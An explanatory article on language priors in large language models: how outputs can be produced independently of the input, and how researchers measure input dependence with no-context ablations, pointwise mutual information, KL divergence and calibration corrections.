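# Language priors and reasoning templates in large language models: when outputs do not depend on the input

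## How a language model produces an answer, and where a prior comes in

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People give chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions, documents or pictures and expect a reply about what they supplied. They often get one, but a model can also produce a fluent, confident answer that would have been much the same without the question, document or picture. Researchers attribute this to a *language prior*, which is the set of probabilities a model gives to possible outputs before taking the specific input into account. This behaviour is harder to judge than an ordinary mistake because the answer may still be right, and relying on a prior is sometimes sensible.

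### From a prompt to a piece of text

Models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but models split words in other languages more often. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers, and produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*, written p(next token | all tokens so far).

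"All tokens so far" covers the operator's standing instructions, the user's message and whatever the model has already written. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that starts with "So long and thanks for" and uses a vocabulary of only four words to keep the arithmetic simple. For the next word, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special end token. Once "all" is in the context, later tokens depend on it just as they depend on what the user typed. An early token that had little basis can therefore influence the rest of the answer.

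The softmax always assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, even when the context lacks the information needed for a good answer.

### Confidence, entropy and being right

*Token confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to a token or an answer. It differs from confidence expressed in words in the model's output, such as "I'm 90% sure". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that how researchers compare the two can change which looks more reliable, even when the answers are the same.

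*Entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed, or H = −Σ p log₂ p. For the four words above, this is 0.52 + 0.53 + 0.41 + 0.29 = 1.75 bits. The maximum for four words is 2 bits, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is 0, when one word is certain.

Low entropy indicates that the model is confident, but not why. A user can lower the entropy without adding any information about the sentence by lowering the *temperature*, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95 and reduces the entropy to about 0.3 bits. A temperature of 10 brings the probabilities of the four words to between 0.23 and 0.27.

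Confidence also differs from correctness, and the usual way to compare them is *calibration*. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain that a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of inputs should be right on 80% of them. They found that models are well calibrated after their first stage of training when they answer in a word or a sentence, but that later training on instructions breaks this calibration, as does step-by-step reasoning. This is partly because training targets the next token, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out, rather than the correctness of a finished response.

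In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on a single answer label in question after question on multiple-choice tests, so their confidence hardly varied. Mistral's instruction-following models were an exception. Among models trained to reason at length, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated their probability on one label, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs over several options.

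Müller and colleagues warn that a model whose confidence is stuck at one value can still score well on calibration, provided that value happens to match its average accuracy. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that an output depends on its input. For example, a weather forecaster who gave the yearly frequency of rain as the chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated over the year without ever checking the weather.

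The reverse problem is that the same probability "may have vastly different supporting evidence" (*Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, 2026). Someone might give a coin a 50% chance of heads because they know nothing about it, or because they have flipped it a thousand times and about half the flips came up heads.

### Prior odds and evidence

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means what one believes before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule says how to move from there to a *posterior*, the belief afterwards. In terms of odds:

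posterior odds = prior odds × weight of evidence

The weight of evidence, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose a drawer holds two kinds of bent coin. One kind lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%, and there are three times as many of the first kind. If we pick a coin at random, the prior odds that it favours heads are 3 to 1. We flip it and it lands tails. That result has a probability of 0.25 if the coin favours heads and 0.75 if it favours tails, so the weight is one third and the odds drop to 1 to 1. A second tail makes them 1 to 3. If nobody flips the coin, the weight is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Answering "probably heads" is then correct. It would be an error only after a run of tails, or if the speaker claimed to have watched the coin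 land.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested a version of this on small open models. They first used 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model favoured heads. They then stated the coin's bias in the prompt. This had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-trained versions did somewhat better. Listing actual flips worked much better than describing the coin. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, but they still didn't match it after a hundred.

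Most of the remaining error came from the poor starting point and little from faulty updating, though the models behaved as if older flips counted for less than recent ones. Gupta and colleagues test only whether the models' predictions behave as if they were Bayesian, and do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Their result also means that whether a model uses a fact can depend on whether the prompt states it or shows it through examples.

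A language model computes a distribution from the whole context at once, without the separate prior that a statistician would write down. Its "prior" describes what its outputs look like when the specific evidence is missing, so researchers have to recover it from behaviour. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) fed each of GPT-4's inferences into the next, forming a chain that eventually samples from the prior. On tasks such as predicting everyday quantities, the recovered priors broadly resembled those of human participants. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) instead works backwards from a model's answers to the prior that would explain them.

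Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, asked Llama 3 to guess the solution to a simple cipher before they supplied the coded text, then looked for those guesses inside the network as it worked on real ciphers. Some layers correlated strongly with the guesses and others not at all. A prior therefore leaves traces in particular layers, but these correlations do not show that it is a separate component that could be removed.

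A model therefore also has different priors depending on which parts of the input remain. If a photograph is removed but the question about it is kept, the wording still limits the answer, as "What breed is the dog?" already rules out cats.

### How training builds in defaults

Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training, and each can leave a model with answers it tends to give when nothing in the prompt favors a different answer.

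In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network predicts the next token over billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The model learns to reproduce what usually follows in that text. This is how it learns that the square root of 4 is 2, and also how, after enough sentences beginning "The professor said that", it learns to continue them with "he".

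The product of this stage, a *base model*, is trained to produce plausible text, which is not always correct. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, note that a good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the error, and a base model may also produce one. They also gave 13 base models thousands of prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where the natural continuation, "Sam made dinner", is valid logic. They then replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner", from which "Ann had lunch" does not follow. Most of the models completed both versions in the same way, with the name and phrase that the prompt had not yet repeated. Their output depends on the input, because they copy words from it, but not on whether the conclusion follows.

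*Instruction tuning* then trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Developers wrap each pair in a *chat template*, the fixed role markers and special tokens that surround a conversation. *Magpie* (2024) describes the Llama 3 template, in which a header naming the user precedes the query, and an end-of-turn marker and a header naming the assistant follow it. Chan and colleagues observe that in this training data the text after the assistant header always carries out the instruction successfully. The header thus becomes a cue for a complete and cooperative answer, and it is present even when the user's attachment is missing.

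The template also brings a particular style of answer, which RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes as direct, conversational, concise and formatted in Markdown. The template can even narrow the subject matter. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked for a random news item. The bare instruction produced headlines on sport, health and politics, while the same words inside the full template produced mostly science.

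*Preference alignment* shows a model two responses to a prompt and trains it towards the one that people, or another model, ranked higher. Jurafsky and Martin print a few such pairs. For "What is malaria?", the preferred response is a definition and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That choice is reasonable, but many pairs like it would teach a model to favour an answer over an admission of ignorance. In another pair, which asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred response opens with "I don't really know" and then says something false. A false response can be preferred because raters only have to find it better than the other one.

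The last stage is *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text before its final answer, and training makes the response more probable if the answer is correct. Because training rewards the whole response, habitual openings and stock reasoning steps can become more likely along with the steps needed to reach the answer. These habits can appear even when the prompt contains no problem. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. One sample began "Okay, so I need to figure out the value of the expression" and started solving an infinite nested square root.

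### A photo that failed to upload

Suppose a user attaches a picture of a dachshund and asks what breed the dog is, but the upload fails without warning. The model receives only the chat template and the question, and the softmax still yields a distribution over possible next tokens. Some probability may go to openings such as "I don't see a photo". If the software picks "The dog in your photo is a" instead, the later tokens have to continue that sentence, and a common breed like Labrador is a likely way to finish it.

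In a made-up example, a model's prior odds are 10 to 1 for Labrador over dachshund. With no photo, the weight of evidence is 1 and the odds stay at 10 to 1. "Labrador" is then a fair guess, and it does no harm if the reply calls it a guess, but presenting it as something observed is an error. Suppose the upload succeeds and the photo clearly shows a dachshund. A model that makes full use of the photo might give it a weight of 1,000 to 1 for dachshund, so dachshund would lead by 100 to 1. A model that makes poor use of it might give it a weight of only 5 to 1. Labrador would still lead by 2 to 1, and the model would answer wrongly even though the photo had some effect.

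Reliance on a prior is hardest to spot when the dog in the photo really is a Labrador. The reply is correct and highly confident, so the user has no reason to doubt it, but the model might have written the same sentence without the photo. The user can't tell from the reply alone. Testing this requires asking again without the photo, comparing the two answers, and then working out how much the comparison proves.

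## How dependence on the input is defined and measured

Asking the breed question again without the photo is a *no-context ablation*. In this test, a researcher removes the question, passage, image or other evidence, keeps the rest of the prompt, and compares the outputs. The *null input* is whatever replaces the missing evidence, such as an empty string, the text "N/A" or a blank image. Researchers can measure how much an answer changes in several ways, which can give different results. A model may also respond to a blank image as if it were a picture of something.

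### A definition by degree

Let x be the evidence under test, ∅ the null input and y a possible output. The instructions, answer options and chat template stay the same in both runs. The model gives y the probability p(y | x) in one run and p(y | ∅) in the other, and y is *input-agnostic* to the extent that the two are close. The usual comparison is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

dependence of y on x = log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y | ∅) ]

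A value of 0 bits means that the evidence did not change the probability of y, +1 bit means that it doubled the probability, and −1 bit means that it halved it. No particular value marks where an output starts to "use" its input, so a yes-or-no verdict requires choosing a threshold.

Suppose a model has to say whether a passage supports a claim. Without the passage, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and "no" 0.20. With the passage, it gives "yes" 0.70 and "no" 0.30. The answer is "yes" both times, so comparing only the answers would miss the passage's effect. The log-ratio of the probabilities with and without the passage is log₂(0.70/0.80), or about −0.19 bits, for "yes" and log₂(0.30/0.20), or about +0.58 bits, for "no". The passage moved the model towards "no", but not enough to overcome its initial preference for "yes". It multiplied the odds of "yes" by 7/12, from 4:1 to 7:3.

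"Yes" may still be the right answer. If four in five such claims are true and this passage is only weak evidence against one of them, 70% is a sensible estimate of the probability that the claim is true. The log-ratio measures how much the evidence changed the estimate and in which direction, but not whether the starting estimate was reasonable.

### Scoring one answer

This log-ratio is called *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) when its denominator is the probability of y with no context. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) used PMI to score multiple-choice answers from OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, so most of it goes to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool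 bath" gets little and can lose to a more common phrase like "cup". Dividing by each phrase's probability without the question removes this disadvantage.

It is hard to estimate p(y), the probability of a phrase without the input. Holtzman and colleagues found that models' estimates of it varied wildly, since models aren't trained to produce fragments of text without context. Their solution, *domain-conditional PMI*, uses a short stub of the task as the null input. To score "it was 3 AM" as an ending for "The bar closed because", they divide its probability after the full sentence opening by its probability after "because" alone.

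With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%. A further test chose answers by the denominator of the ratio alone, to check whether the model was using the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 62.2% this way and only 58.5% when given the passage and question.

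Calculating pointwise mutual information (PMI) requires the model's probabilities, which some providers do not return. *PromptNCE* (2026) therefore studies whether PMI can be estimated using prompts alone, by asking a model for probability estimates and combining them.

*Pointwise V-information* looks similar but answers a question about data. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, start from the observation that encrypting a sentence destroys none of its information in the classical sense, yet makes its sentiment much harder to predict. They wanted to measure the information that a given family of models, V, can actually use. Their recipe is to fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs with their correct labels and a second copy on empty strings with the same labels. The score for an item is then

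log₂ (probability of the correct label from the first copy, given the input) − log₂ (probability of the correct label from the second copy, given an empty string)

If the probabilities in the example above came from two such copies, the passage would score +0.58 bits if the correct answer was "no" and −0.19 if it was "yes". A negative score means the model would have predicted the answer better without the input, which can happen when an item is mislabelled. The second copy trains on the labels, so its baseline reflects how common each label is in the dataset. In an ordinary ablation, the baseline is the probabilities the model already assigns without the input.

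Fine-tuning two copies of a very large model is expensive. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the copies with two prompts, one with a few worked examples and one with the same labels but blank inputs. Lu, Chen and colleagues call the resulting scores stable, and the average score did not differ significantly between sets of examples, but scores for individual items varied more. The median correlation between scores from different example sets was 0.71, and the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of cases, so a single item's score from one prompt is weak evidence.

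Recent work mostly uses one pretrained model to compute probabilities both with and without the input. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) averages the log-probability of a sampled response's tokens with and without the question, at every layer of the network. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) takes the log-ratio of a model's perplexity on a reference answer with and without the image. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so this log-ratio is again a PMI, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Researchers who keep the original V-information, as in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), have to assume that training found the best model in the family, which is not guaranteed with large language models.

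### Comparing whole distributions

Each possible answer has its own log-ratio. To get one number for an item, one can average them, weighting each by the probability the model gives that answer when it has the evidence. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y | x) log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y | ∅) ]

For the passage above, this is 0.70 × (−0.19) + 0.30 × 0.58, or about 0.04 bits, which is a small shift overall. The measure is never negative, so it gives the size of a change but not its direction.

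The KL divergence is most useful for long outputs, where a researcher can compute it at each token. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to find the words in a model's reasoning that depend on the picture. A measure based only on the chosen token would miss cases where the image changes only the relative probabilities of the other candidates. The same paper tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL, and found it slightly but consistently less effective for training. Sometimes the direction of the change also matters. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) gives each token a signed score between −1 and 1 according to how its probability changes when noise covers the image. Tokens that score below −0.25 were more likely without the image, but a divergence would count them as image-dependent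 along with all the others.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) justifies the KL divergence as the information the image supplies about the next token. This holds exactly only if the null distribution equals the model's average distribution over real images. Otherwise, the average divergence equals that information plus the KL divergence between the real average and the null distribution. An unusual null input can therefore make a model appear to depend on its images more than it does.

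### The retained share

Many evaluations report only accuracy. The natural summary is then the *retained share*, the part of a model's above-chance score that survives when the input goes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, write it as

R = 100 × (score without input − chance) / (full score − chance)

A model that scores 85% on a four-option test and 40% with the questions missing has an R of 100 × (40 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 25%. R is 0% if accuracy falls to chance without the questions and 100% if it doesn't fall at all.

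R can depend heavily on the accuracy chosen as "chance". BoolQ has two possible answers, but they are unbalanced, so always giving the more common one scores 62.2%. The largest GPT-3 scored 62.5% with the passages. If chance were set at 50%, a model that always gave the more common answer would appear to retain 12.2 of 12.5 points, or 98%. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) instead sets chance to the accuracy of the best constant answer, so a model that ignores its input scores at most 0. On BoolQ, that would leave the full score only 0.3 points above chance, and dividing by such a small number would mean that a few items could change R greatly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate intervals for their figures from 1,000 random resamples of the test items.

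R also compares totals, so it can hide which items a model got right. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested models on 960 questions about images. Accuracy was 49% to 60% without the images and 57% to 94% with them. The paper then recalculated its main index for each model using only the items that model had answered incorrectly without the image, which numbered 317 to 498 depending on the model. A correct answer on one of these items is harder to attribute to the prior.

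### What to delete and what to keep

An ablation tests different things depending on which part of the input is deleted. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and says whether the first implies (or "entails") the second. Deleting both tests whether the model favours one label, while deleting only the premise tests whether the hypothesis alone reveals the answer. In *Task Calibration*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B with only the premise and with only the hypothesis. On SciTail, a set of science sentences, more than 90% of the model's wrong answers to the full pair matched its answer to the hypothesis alone. This suggests that many of the errors came from the hypothesis, although with only two labels a fair number of matches would occur by chance.

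The deleted part can also be smaller than a sentence. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) measured V-information while hiding selected words. In the inference dataset SNLI, the full pairs carried 0.969 bits about the label, and the words shared by premise and hypothesis carried 0.289 bits by themselves. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, a list of offensive words carried 0.563 of the 0.649 bits. The rest of a tweet therefore matters at a tolerance of 0.01 bits, their default, but not at 0.1 bits, which they also consider reasonable.

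Everything except the input has to stay identical, including the wording and the worked examples, because a model's preferences depend on the whole set-up. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured the average preference of 12 open models for each answer label and tested whether corrections based on those measurements worked in other settings. A correction kept most of its benefit in only 10% of cases when it came from a different prompt format, 10% from a different model in the same family, and 22% from a different dataset. A null run from an earlier version of a prompt is therefore a poor baseline for the current version.

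Adding an instruction such as "if you can't see the image, guess" raises the same problem. It may be necessary, since a model that declines to answer gives nothing to score. But if only the null run includes the instruction, the two runs differ in both the image and the instruction, and either could have changed the answer, so the instruction should go into both runs.

### Choosing the null input

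Some models will not run without an image, so the image must be replaced rather than removed. *HumanVQA* sent a text-only prompt to the models that accept it and a uniform mid-grey image to the rest. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used a black image for every model so that the conditions matched. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a blank image because the detectors under test need the network's internal representation of an image.

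The type of blank image seems to matter little. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered a question it should have declined. The rate was 72.6% with a black image, 73.2% with white, 73.6% with noise and 74.6% with grey, all within each other's margins of error.

Measured dependence on an image can vary greatly with whether the test replaces the image or removes it. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tests models that choose an action from a picture of a road. The small model SmolVLM chose the same action as before on 90% of frames when the researchers replaced the picture with a grey rectangle, but on only 10% when they removed the image and left only the text. Its choice therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt contains an image but depends little on what the image shows. A researcher who ran only the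 text-only test could wrongly conclude that SmolVLM was using the content of the picture.

The alternative to a blank is a real input from another item. It resembles what the model normally receives, and averaging the model's outputs over many swaps approximates its average output over real inputs, which is the baseline that the information-theoretic reading of KL requires. However, a swapped image contains evidence of its own. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers depended heavily on the image. When given a wrong image from the same domain, the model gave a different answer for 87% of the question groups and switched from answering to declining in only 1%.

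### How many runs, and what to record

When a model samples its tokens, its output can change between identical prompts. The rate at which this happens is the *noise floor*, and an ablation is evidence of dependence only if it changes the output more often than that. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* measured both rates on 144 frames per model. Kimi K3 chose a different action on 77% of frames when a blank replaced the image and on 79% when it received the same image twice. The difference of −2 points is no evidence of dependence on the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its action on 60% of frames with a blank and on 2% with the same image, a difference of 58 points.

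When answer probabilities are available, measuring dependence with them takes far fewer runs than sampling answers repeatedly. In the passage example, one run of each prompt gives the exact probabilities of "yes", 0.80 and 0.70. With sampled answers, it would take about 150 samples per prompt before that gap was twice its standard error. Always taking the most likely answer would never reveal the gap, because both prompts would return "yes" every time. However, the probabilities usually cover only a short answer label, which may differ from what the model would write if it could reason first.

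Failed runs also need to be counted. In the road test, 28% of Kimi K2.6's replies gave no usable action, so agreement figures calculated from the other replies cover only a selected group of frames.

### Subtracting the null preference

The ratio p(y | x) / p(y | ∅) measures dependence, but one can also use it to choose an answer by taking the option with the highest ratio instead of the highest probability. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this as *contextual calibration* in *Calibrate Before Use*. The name refers to zeroing a weighing scale and has little to do with matching confidence to accuracy. They found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the prompt's examples, appeared near the prompt's end, or were common in its training text. Reordering four example film reviews could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

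"Calibrate Before Use" puts "N/A" where the next review would go, after the labelled examples. GPT-3 should then give "Positive" and "Negative" equal probability, but with one prompt it gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, the method divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", which is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms, and picks the label with the largest result. In the passage example, "yes" has a probability of 0.70 with the real input and 0.80 with the null input, so it scores 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. "No" scores 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, so the answer changes to "no".

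The gains could be large. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 went from 43.9% to 73.9% on sorting news stories by topic. Zhao and colleagues also compared null inputs, with these accuracies:

| Null input | Film reviews, one example | News topics, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
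| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |

Every content-free input beat no correction, but scores varied by about ten points between inputs on each task, and random typing did as well as or better than "N/A". The final method uses the average over three of these inputs.

In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) object that "N/A" is not free of content. In their main example, the model reads a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence answers the question, with "entailment" as the label for yes. Filling both slots with "N/A" produces two identical texts, which look like a clear case of entailment, so the null input itself biases the model towards that label. The correction then carries this bias into every real item. Filling the slots with random words from the dataset did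 not solve the problem, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model picks up chance relations between the words.

Their replacement, *batch calibration*, uses real test items instead of a null input. It averages the model's output over a batch of these items, without needing their correct answers, and treats that average as the preference to remove. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that with two labels, all these corrections predict "positive" when the log-odds exceed some reference point. They differ only in whether that reference point comes from "N/A" prompts, random words, the bare task or the average of the test batch.

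Later results support the objection in part. Bhatt and Ivanova found that, with two worked examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by between 9.5 and 14 points on the four subject groups of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It also made the model's choice of answer letters more lopsided. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points. On the two inference datasets, however, where the argument about "N/A" should apply most strongly, contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 11.7 and 8.7 points, and on one of them it beat batch calibration by a wide margin. Whether a null input is neutral is hard to predict from the task's form and seems to need checking for each task and prompt.

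### Centring the scores

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis apply the idea of an average baseline to the ablation itself. Removing part of an input can destroy information the model needed, and it can also push the model towards one label, an *answer bias*. Raw accuracy doesn't separate these effects, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each label's mean score across all items in a condition from its score on each item, then choose the label with the highest result.

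For example, a model given damaged inputs might assign "yes" probabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on three items whose correct answers are "no", "no" and "yes". It answers "yes" each time and gets one right. The log-odds are 1.22, 2.00 and 3.17 bits in favour of "yes", with a mean of 2.13. Subtracting the mean from each gives −0.91, −0.13 and +1.04, which makes all three answers correct. The model had still ranked the items correctly, but its bias towards "yes" made the first two answers wrong.

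Raw and centred accuracy can differ substantially. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the inference dataset MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of items, up from 52% with the nouns in place. It retained 22% of its above-chance score by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. GPT-4o lost 28.2 points by raw accuracy and 20.9 by centred accuracy. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no answer scores, so their figures are raw and may understate what they retained.

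Centring fails when the ablation leaves the same prompt for every item, because every item then gets the same scores and subtracting the mean leaves nothing to rank. It also assumes that the labels are about equally common; otherwise, subtracting the mean removes a base rate that the model is right to use. Bhatt and Ivanova deal with this by estimating the mean on a small set with equal numbers of each correct answer, which requires knowing those answers. They find that 100 questions are generally enough.

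The central difficulty for all these corrections is telling whether a measured preference is a fault or useful knowledge. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) reports a correction that helped one model and hurt another. The task was to sort satellite images into ten kinds of land. Shown a plain grey square, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL put half its probability on brushland. It also overused brushland on real images, and dividing out the grey-square preference raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 62.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version put 80% on "lake or sea", perhaps because a flat grey square looks like water from above. Its errors on real images involved brushland and housing instead, so the correction adjusted for a preference it did not show on those images, and accuracy fell by 3 points.

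On A-OKVQA, where every photo comes with its own question and four options, the Qwen models that Zhang tested picked the correct option 41% to 45% of the time when a grey square replaced the photo. Their preferences without the photo contained real knowledge about which answers are likely, and dividing them out lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 9 points. Averaging a model's answer probabilities over real items did not help, because the averages had correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 with how often each answer was correct. Zhang suggests calculating this correlation on some labelled items before correcting anything. If it is near zero, the preference is probably a bias and dividing it out is reasonable, and if it is above about 0.5, the preference should stay.

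## What removing the input can and cannot prove

Researchers usually run a no-context ablation to argue that, since the model answers the same without the input, it does not use the input. This argument needs three premises.

1. The model gives the same answer with the input and without it.
2. The two runs differ only in whether the model has the evidence.
3. If evidence makes no difference to the answer, the model did not use it.

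Each of these can be false in practice.

### The same answer at different odds

Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B. Without the passage, its odds are 19 to 1 in favour of A, or 95%. The passage favours B by 3 to 1, so a model that weighs it correctly ends up at 19 to 3, or about 86% for A. The model answers A with or without the passage, even though the passage almost tripled the probability of B, from 5% to 14%. A second independent passage of the same strength would bring A down to 68%, and a third would change the answer to B.

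Sticking with A is also the right decision here if the 19-to-1 odds are accurate. Out of 100 cases with this evidence, A is correct in about 86, and a model that switched to B would get all of those wrong. Following a prior is sound when it matches how often each answer is true for items of that kind and the evidence is too weak to reverse it. It leads to errors when the prior comes from a different population. For example, a model with a prior favoring Labradors will do well on dog photos in general but badly on photos from a dachshund club.

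The shift from 95% to 86% can matter even if the answer stays the same. A doctor might accept a 5% chance of a serious disease but order a test at 14%.

An answer that stays the same when the input is removed is weak evidence that the model ignored the input, unless the input should have changed the answer. Items where the input clearly favours a different answer from the prior provide stronger evidence.

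### An answer with two sufficient causes

The idea that a cause must make a difference goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods for studying neural networks rely on this idea. They change an input or a component and observe the output. Such methods systematically miss causes when several are present and each is sufficient alone. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as involving causes that "fail to be necessary for the effects they contribute to".

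In a related case, *preemption*, one cause produces the outcome, but a second cause would have produced it if the first had been absent. A student might work out from an exam question that the answer is C, but would have guessed C from the options anyway. Covering up the question would not change the answer, even though the student used the question to reach it.

Mueller also discusses a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker would have survived without the boulder, but they ducked because of it. Similarly, a passage can change a model's intermediate steps without changing its final answer.

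Researchers can separate two sufficient causes by making them point to different answers. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this for natural language inference, a task in which each input pairs a premise with a hypothesis. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once on full pairs and once on hypotheses alone. The hypothesis-only version, called a partial-input baseline, scored 70%, and the full version scored 91%. Many researchers had taken such baseline scores as a sign that models trained on full pairs also rely on the hypothesis.

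Srikanth and Rudinger then picked items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple model based on word sequences had answered correctly. They rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise, in which she walks an ox in a green field, contradicts this hypothesis, and the new one, in which she is on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, supports it. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old label.

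The full RoBERTa model mostly followed the edits. It averaged 73% on 300 edited SNLI items and about 75% on another 300 from a related dataset, where the task is to say whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. The word-sequence model scored only 16% and 24%. RoBERTa's accuracy varied with the type of edit. It was 90% on items changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% (21 of 50) on items changed from neutral to entailment. The hypothesis may still have influenced some answers, although hand-edited items could also just be harder.

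Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high score means that a model trained on the full data could be ignoring the context, but it doesn't prove that the model does so. The baseline is a separate model that saw only the hypothesis during training.

### A missing input is an unusual input

Deleting the premise from the full model's input avoids comparing two different models, but a model trained on pairs of sentences was not trained on hypotheses alone. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the test therefore cannot show whether the model's answer reflects a disregard for the premise or just its behaviour on unfamiliar input.

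Removing the input can mislead in both directions. The model may reach the same answer through a fallback that it never uses when the input is present, or it may change its answer only because the prompt looks broken. SmolVLM, the small model in the road test, changed its action far more often when the picture was missing than when it was greyed out. Models can also behave differently when a prompt asks them to guess than when it implies that an image is attached.

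Elazar and colleagues' Counterfactual Attentiveness Test replaces the premise with one from another randomly chosen item instead of deleting it. The two sentences should then be unrelated, so the correct label is "neutral". The test uses only items that the model did not first label "neutral", and the score is the percentage of these on which the model changes its prediction.

The results were less favourable than Srikanth and Rudinger's for some models and datasets. Fine-tuned models changed their prediction 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, a small inference dataset with two labels, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI, a larger dataset with three. On visual questions, the image model BLIP changed its answer 90% of the time when given a different question, but only 65% of the time when given a different picture.

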